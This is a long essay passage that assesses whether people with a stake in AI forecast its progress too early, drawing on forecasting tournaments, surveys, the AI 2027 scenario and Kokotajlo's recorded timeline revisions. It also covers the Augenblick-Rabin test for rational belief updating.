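Simon and Minsky had laboratories and reputations that depended on AI, so their forecasts fit the view that people with a stake in AI expect it sooner. But they had also watched programs go from nothing to proving theorems within a few years, and they didn't know that recognising a face would be harder for a machine than logic. An outsider extrapolating from the same progress might have made the same mistake. Michie's poll showed that by 1973 most people in the field were less hopeful.

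Ray Kurzweil's stake is also public. In 2004 he co-wrote a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. His earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil reviewed the 2009 list himself and judged 86% of it correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who also tested the Maes-Garreau law, then had volunteers assess the predictions independently, and they rated only a little over 40% true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 list, volunteers rated about a quarter of it true or weakly true and roughly half plainly false. Most of the errors put developments too early. For example, Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers.

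Yudkowsky's early forecasts best fit the argument that personal meaning influences predictions about AI, since he had called superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed these forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom to arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably kill everyone. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

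That forecast gave Yudkowsky a central part in history within ten years, which fits the argument about meaning. But he was only about 21, and people of that age can be overconfident without needing their work to matter. He has since disowned what he wrote in those years. Garfinkel wanted to persuade readers not to defer to Yudkowsky too heavily, so he looked mainly for mistakes, and his examples can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong.

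### Confident sceptics

Sceptics have also been wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might be too bored with chess to play. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. A program beat one of the world's best players 19 years later.

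Hofstadter thought chess required the depth of a whole mind, and Hut loved Go, so someone could also suspect motivated reasoning in their predictions about these games. People remember these predictions because they failed clearly. To compare groups fairly, we need numerical forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, and most of those are recent.

### Forecasting tournaments since 2021

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests. They expected the best system to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the best system had solved 50.3%. But progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberate interference.

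A larger comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The outcomes of 38 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

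| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events that all happened, the superforecasters' forecasts have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who usually have less at stake, underestimated it more.

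One invested forecaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did better than Paul Christiano at predicting an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Yudkowsky still thought a gold medal unlikely, so this result is only slight evidence in his favour.

The experts' lead on AI didn't extend to all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had almost identical accuracy, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions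 concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Even so, extending the trend, which career interests can't bias, was more accurate than forecasters with a stake in the outcome and those without one.

The climate questions help show whether the experts had better judgement or just tended to expect more from their own technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

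Tichy found roughly this pattern among industry experts, and selection or enthusiasm could produce it as easily as a need for meaning. The test is imperfect because the AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so we don't know whether the AI experts would have been just as hopeful about hydrogen.

Accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So the tournament gives us no reason to put more or less trust in people who expect AI to cause a disaster than in people who don't. A more direct test is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

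### The problem that was supposed to take until 2054

The largest known forecasting error of recent years concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

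The exact wording affects how we score this. In the 2023 edition of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when it would be feasible for AI to take a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The researchers' combined forecast was 27 years, the longest for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

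On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The system proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down even when the flow starts smoothly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and that a computer checked it in the programming language Lean. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day after its release.

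The Navier-Stokes proof fits the survey's milestone better than the Riemann proof does. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for part of the Riemann proof, so it fits the condition about human input less well. OpenAI's staff gave their system all six open problems, and it worked on them for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Two mathematicians had been working on closely related problems with OpenAI's tools. The company said its system hadn't seen their work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had improved its models. Even with these reservations, the survey's date was about 28 years too late.

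The researchers in the survey all work on AI, so a professional stake evidently doesn't guarantee an early date. But few of them seem to have been preoccupied with timelines, since only 7.6% of respondents in the 2023 survey said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outperform people at everything. The form of the question also affected their answers. People asked for the year when such machines would have a 50% chance of existing gave dates 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. That difference is larger than most of the biases attributed to motives, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate.

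A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an earlier date, and some forecasters were less pessimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that those experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Todd estimated a 7% chance by December 2027.

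People inside OpenAI were surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI's staff had better information about the system than any outsider, and few people had more reason to want it to succeed.

### Todd's comparison of four groups

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that has encouraged many people to work on AI, so he has a stake in the forecasts. In October 2026 he compared forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

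Many of his examples come from the expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. They include a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete at a given rate of success:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
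| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

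Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. AI had started improving faster in 2024. Because he didn't know whether this would last, he chose figures about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. These are ordinary mistakes of method, and Todd says he had corrected them by the end of 2025.

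His ranking doesn't hold for every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in spring 2026, superforecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts 3.4 and the public 3. The three forecasts were nearly the same, and all were too low. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had put transformative AI at about 2050, also came to think she had underestimated AI progress. On January 14, 2026, she forecast the time horizon at 50% success that AI models would reach by the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours, and her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% interval of 15 to 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative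 (Cotra, 2026).

Cotra now works at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. She warned that the 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That figure isn't strictly comparable with her forecast, but it is close to her median, so she may have been too quick to call herself wrong.

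### A scored group of people like Nora

The best track record for people who resemble Nora comes from a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest reviewed together. Most of the 421 participants found it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If a need for meaning biases people's forecasts toward early dates, a group like this should have overestimated AI progress in 2025.

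| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

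The group was too optimistic about one of the five tests, too pessimistic about two and almost exactly right about the other two. It underestimated revenue by nearly half. The results for FrontierMath look better than they should, because OpenAI announced a model that raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering. The survey also supplied out-of-date revenue figures, although Epoch AI thinks participants would still have guessed far too low with newer ones.

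They overestimated how many other Americans would come to share their concern. Someone who thinks about AI all day may find it hard to imagine how little other people think about it, whether or not they want the subject to matter. Epoch AI compares this to economists' complaint that technologists exaggerate the importance of their technology.

Epoch AI also compared participants who expected superhuman machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group predicted higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who predicted the same test scores could still disagree by decades about when AGI would arrive, because they disagreed about how much the tests had to do with AGI. Accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence about whether Nora is right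 about 2029.

### The boldest scenario and the company leaders

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. Its forecasts have been too fast on average. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% when more data arrived in July, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%.

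The scenario's events take 32 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 75% of that pace, they would take about 43 months (32 ÷ 0.75) and end in November 2028. At 65%, they would take 49 months and end in May 2029. These dates assume a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect.

Some of the scenario's predictions were closer than others. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Progress on time horizons almost exactly matched the model's central forecast, but was only 66% as fast as the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

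*AI 2027* also roughly followed the group's modal forecast, which was earlier than its median, so the group should have expected progress to be slower than in the scenario. The slow pace is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

In November the same group found an error in the other direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. If so, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The group then moved its dates earlier. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate.

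Eleven days later, the technology writer Ramez Naam published nearly the opposite verdict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths in *AI 2027* with data on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At 80% success, the tasks in the scenario were 111 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. If task length doubled every four months, a factor of 111 would mean that AI was about 27 months behind the scenario.

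Both assessments could be right, because they measure different things. AI can speed up research a great deal by doing many short jobs, even if it often fails at long ones. Work inside a company is also messier than a test, with unclear instructions and no automatic way to check the answer. Anyone who wants to show that *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast or too slow can choose the measure that supports their view, which is a good reason to agree on one in advance.

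Company leaders have a large financial stake, and their predicted dates have tended to be early. Todd suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as correct. Three of the four misses were predictions by company leaders about 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce.

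The ledger records the "loudest" predictions, so it probably includes more bad ones than a random sample would. It also counts a date that was wrong by six months the same as one that was wrong by sixty years. Todd's correction accounts for the size of the error, which makes it more useful for estimating when something will happen. Neither can show whether the leaders believed their dates or were trying to attract investors.

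### What the errors imply about motives

From 2021 to 2026, forecasters who gave earlier dates were usually less wrong. People with a stake in AI did tend to give earlier dates than others, which is consistent with the argument about meaning, but the recent record contradicts the claim that they generally expect too much too soon. When bold forecasters were too early, they were off by months or a few years, while the surveyed researchers were 28 years too late about mathematics.

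The record fits somewhat better with the view that other motives make forecasts too late. Superforecasters have a reputation for caution to protect, and a researcher who predicted in 2024 that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem might have sounded foolish. But nobody has shown that such motives caused the errors. A simpler explanation is that forecasters learn that dramatic change is rare and that exciting trends usually slow down. Applying that rule produced good forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture but poor ones for AI.

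Selection could also explain this, if the people who took up the subject were those who had noticed early how quickly AI was improving. Noticing this early would explain both why the people in Epoch AI's survey had signed up for an AI newsletter and why they did well.

### Few separate tests and no neutral judge

There are dozens of results in this record, but far fewer independent tests. When one new model improves at mathematics, programming and using a computer at once, a person who expected fast progress is right three times for a single reason. If every pair of questions has the same correlation, r, then n questions carry about as much information as

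n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament are worth 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3 independent questions. A hundred such questions would be worth only 1.4. The correlation here is invented, but it shows why asking about more benchmarks in the same period helps so little. Invested forecasters may have been right about one thing, that progress would be fast after 2021, and have received credit for it many times.

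A biased forecaster can easily look good on a few related questions. Suppose the evidence in 2022 supported a 15% chance of some result, and Tom forecast exactly that. Nora read the same evidence, but her need for purpose added ten points, so she said 25%. If the result happens, her squared error is 0.56 and his is 0.72, so she appears to be the better forecaster. Over many independent questions, only 15% of such results would happen, and her average error would be 0.1375 against his 0.1275. Her bias would make her score slightly worse in the long run, but four related questions that all came out "yes" would hide it.

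Most of the graders also have a stake in the results. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he now concludes that progress was even faster than he thought. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and their organisation also helped with Epoch AI's review. They don't seem to have chosen the most flattering figures, since averaging the individual predictions would have given a pace of 75% instead of 65%. The tournament results also suggest that people underestimated recent progress, and they come from an organisation whose reputation depends less on AI arriving soon. So that finding looks fairly reliable, but the exact ranking of the groups doesn't.

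The scores also concern tests, revenue and proofs, none of which is transformative AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its results largely support him, except on revenue, which grew faster than either side expected. If there is a long delay between solving problems and changing the economy, people who underestimated progress in mathematics could still be right about when transformative AI will arrive.

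In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Armstrong's volunteers judged that most of his more detailed predictions for 2019 had failed, yet 2029 is now also Nora's median. If AGI arrives around then, that alone won't show that Kurzweil reasoned well. Someone who ignored the evidence and said "within twenty years" every year since 1965 would have been wrong 44 times, then right every year from 2009 onwards.

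## Do invested forecasters revise their dates as evidence requires?

Someone who says "within twenty years" every year isn't learning from events, even if the forecast eventually comes true. We can therefore judge how people revise their forecasts separately from how accurate those forecasts are, and we can do so before AGI arrives. If a need for purpose affects Nora's reasoning, we would expect her to revise her forecast quickly when evidence points to an early date and to find reasons to discount evidence for a late one. If fear of embarrassment affects her more, we would expect the reverse.

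People also revise badly without any motive. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, so even with no stake in the date, Nora might revise her forecast too often in ordinary weeks and too little after something important. A motive becomes a better explanation if she treats equally strong evidence differently depending on whether it points to an earlier or a later date.

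### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In mid-2025 a LessWrong writer called Valentine proposed a date for people in AI safety to reconsider their outlook, in the post *Consider chilling out in 2028*. Valentine had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on reasoning, in 2012. Valentine later described having used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

Valentine expected people in 2028 to admit that timelines had turned out a little longer than they once thought, but to say that AGI was still just around the corner. A friend had compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising. Valentine suggested that some people in AI safety carry emotional pain from infancy and can express it only by describing the world as doomed. Evidence wouldn't relieve such a fear, because evidence hadn't caused it. Valentine didn't insist on this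 explanation and accepted that it might be hard to disprove. Valentine proposed that if January 2028 felt basically like mid-2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the choice of year. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely between 2032 and 2037, so they already expected 2028 to look normal. Such a check might also reveal little about forecasts like Nora's, which gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose Tom gives it 1%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours Tom's view by only 1.1 to 1, because he gave that outcome 99% and Nora gave it 90%.

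Valentine had mostly heard from people worried about the next few years and hadn't known that so many people expected later dates. Others in the discussion pointed out that the shortest forecasts get the most attention, which could make AGI seem permanently imminent even if nobody revised badly. If journalists quote whoever has the earliest date each year, their readers will always hear that AGI is close, although each forecaster may have kept the same date. A fair test of how forecasters revise their dates therefore has to follow the same people over time.

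Valentine worried that waiting until the 2030s would just give people another decade to avoid the question, and asked what they could observe sooner. One possible sign was that timelines would keep turning out longer than the consensus, though Valentine thought this would be a slow and noisy way to detect a problem.

A date that keeps receding can also be reasonable. One reader of the post thought that a single clever insight would close at least half the remaining distance to AGI. Valentine replied that this kind of idea had been frightening the community for as long as Valentine had been part of it. But suppose AGI depends on one discovery that has a 20% chance of happening each year. The median date is then always about three years away, and each year without the discovery pushes it back by a year. A forecaster can keep saying "about three years" at first without making a mistake. However,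 the chance of ten years in a row without the discovery is about 11%, and the chance of twenty is about 1%, so after that long the forecaster should doubt the 20% estimate.

### The flying saucer study

The comparison between AI forecasters and religious believers suggests that forecasters might become more committed when a predicted date passes. That expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin predicted a catastrophic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. According to the book, when neither arrived, the group held to its beliefs more firmly and began recruiting. The story became a standard illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events.

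Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues that Martin recanted, her group dissolved, and its efforts to win converts stopped, which is nearly the opposite of what the book reported. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly's evidence includes newspapers and magazines of the time, one researcher's own notes, and what became of the group's members. Kelly also accuses the researchers of fabricating psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. If Kelly is right, we can't learn from the book what the group would have done on its own.

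The blog Skeptophilia notes that later studies of other groups that had predicted an apocalypse generally did not find the same reaction. One was Hardyck and Braden's 1962 study of a Pentecostal sect. In a LessWrong discussion of *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, one reader observed that Festinger and his colleagues had also made a dramatic prediction, which failed when they tested it. On Kelly's account, the psychologists defended their theory more stubbornly than Martin did hers.

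The same discussion raised a problem for Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", which relies on the book. Yudkowsky argued that doubters leave after a failure, so the remaining group is more committed on average. This selection effect could still occur among AI forecasters, but the best-known example no longer gives us much reason to assume that they will ignore a missed date.

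### A test for changes of mind

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a way to check revisions without knowing what evidence people saw or how they should have interpreted it. It compares two quantities for a yes-or-no event to which someone gives probability p:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

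If someone updates rationally, the movement in their beliefs should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should also be becoming more certain.

Suppose Nora forecasts each month whether AI will pass a certain engineering exam by the end of the year:

| Month | Nora's probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.50 | | 0.25 |
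| February | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| March | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| April | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 |
| May | 0.60 | 0.0625 | 0.24 |

Her movement adds up to 0.105, but her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. If AI then passes the exam, her probability rises from 0.6 to 1, which adds 0.16. Her total movement is then 0.265, close to the total fall in uncertainty of 0.25. If AI doesn't pass, her probability falls from 0.6 to 0, which adds 0.36. Her total movement is then 0.465, while the total fall in uncertainty is still 0.25.

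The rule works because rational people can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If Nora expected to be at 40% next month, she should already be at 40%. For a single revision from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). Since q should equal p on average, this difference should average zero.

But the two quantities needn't match in any single case. Suppose Tom forecasts whether two tossed coins will both land heads, starting at 25%. If the first is tails, he drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, he rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. These two cases are equally likely, so his average movement is 0.1875, which equals his initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. Even though Tom reasons perfectly, his movement is much larger than his initial uncertainty half the time.

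So a single sequence of forecasts has to be extreme before it is evidence that someone updated irrationally. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational person has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than 2.07, and their simulations suggested that the true limit is about 1.31. Nora's 0.465 is well below both figures. To reach 2.07, she would have to swing between 40% and 60% more than fifty times. A single sequence of very small changes can never show that a forecaster moved too little, however stubborn she seems.

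Combining many questions makes the test much stronger. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about a dozen settled questions like Nora's. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, people moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Excess movement is therefore common in forecasts on many subjects, so finding it in Nora's wouldn't show that her stake in AI had caused it.

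The test also isn't designed to detect bias in one direction. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that a different version would probably be better at detecting motivated beliefs, if we know which belief the motive favours. Researchers could check whether Nora's probabilities for early AI milestones usually fell afterwards. If a wish had inflated them, later evidence should on average bring them down.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

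Few forecasters have documented their revisions as fully as Daniel Kokotajlo, who has made AI forecasting his career. In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project listed his medians since 2018, with dated quotations for most of them. Some early entries are rough conversions, such as the median of perhaps 2070 that the project derived from his estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. By late 2022 his median for AGI was 2027, and it stayed there for two years.

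His later revisions concern two milestones. The project now uses "AGI" for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earlier milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Main reason given |
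|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | No change since late 2022 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | Discussion of the year's progress with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | A new forecasting model |
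| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | New estimates based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The return to 2027 partly reflects a change in the milestone being forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a range covering their different views. Kokotajlo's AGI median may therefore have returned to 2027 or remained later. The group's dates since August also assume no deliberate slowdown.

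A published scenario can keep an old date for ordinary reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because "it would be annoying to change".

Ryan Greenblatt was the forecaster Kokotajlo credited in August 2025. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought AI might by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. Kokotajlo accepted this as a reason for a later date.

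Kokotajlo's next revision is harder to explain by a need to have been right. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Most of the change came from correcting how the group had modelled AI's contribution to AI research, not from new events. The result clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. If Violet Hour is right that people accept new events more easily than their own old mistakes, we would expect him to have resisted this correction more than he did.

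His median AGI date moved about three and a half years later during 2025, and he seems to have been glad. In the discussion of Valentine's post, he wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have lengthening timelines again. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that he said he felt fear, sadness and anger when the dates moved earlier again in November 2026. People can be wrong about what they want, but nothing in these statements suggests that he finds early dates comforting.

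Some revisions towards earlier dates depend on judgements that a wish could influence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that Kokotajlo reduced the task length he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, that judgement brought the date forward by about six months. Most of the other reasons for his revision were measurements, including newer data on time horizons.

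Social influence may also have affected some revisions. Lifland recalled that his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines, though he had forgotten his other reasons. He may have learned something from these people or simply conformed. But in 2025 he pushed his date back from 2031 to 2035, partly because of corrections to the group's model.

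### Was the November revision too large?

The November update came five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues said they had hurried because the subject was urgent, and that their post might contain modelling errors. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in how fast Anthropic was adding computing power for training couldn't explain the speed-up, but according to 凤凰网, the public version of the report omits the evidence.

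When a measurement is very surprising, it may be wrong, or the model that made it surprising may be. Suppose that the chance of so much acceleration was 4%, the upper limit from Kokotajlo's model, and that METR would report such a result 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. The odds that it was true would be:

(0.04 × 0.8) : (0.96 × 0.1) = 0.032 : 0.096, or 1 to 3

That is a probability of only 25%. To be much more confident, the group had to distrust its own model, trust METR's methods more than in this example, or have other evidence. It did look for other evidence. Anthropic had published figures on how much of its research AI was automating, and extending that trend gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. But extending employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028.

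Other forecasters also moved towards earlier dates after reading METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called it a strong reason to shorten timelines. Cotra, quoted in Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), described it as the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Their similar reactions make it less likely that the group's response came from something peculiar to Kokotajlo, but they also work on or write about AI risk, so they may share a stake.

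In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Mowshowitz thought many people were correcting an earlier "failure to update", since the AI companies had been reporting rapid progress for months. If that applies to the AI Futures Project, the project had been too slow to accept evidence for early dates, which is the opposite of what the argument about meaning predicts.

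In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people revised too much. Tadepalli first wrote an explanation that largely confirmed the findings of METR's report on the automation of AI research, but became less comfortable with that position over the following weeks. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field, because the data needed for those fields may be hard to collect. METR's findings don't address that doubt. If this argument is right, the group had better grounds for moving its date for a Superhuman AI Researcher than for raising its probability of AGI.

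### What 2027 and 2028 could show

Kokotajlo may be following the evidence. He moved his forecast later when progress disappointed him or his model proved wrong, and earlier when progress accelerated. Alternatively, he may change the date but always keep AGI imminent. His AGI median was about two and a half years away in January 2025 and nearly five in January 2026, so he wasn't simply repeating the same interval. But since December 2022 the median has never been more than five years away, which could be a limit he is unwilling to cross.

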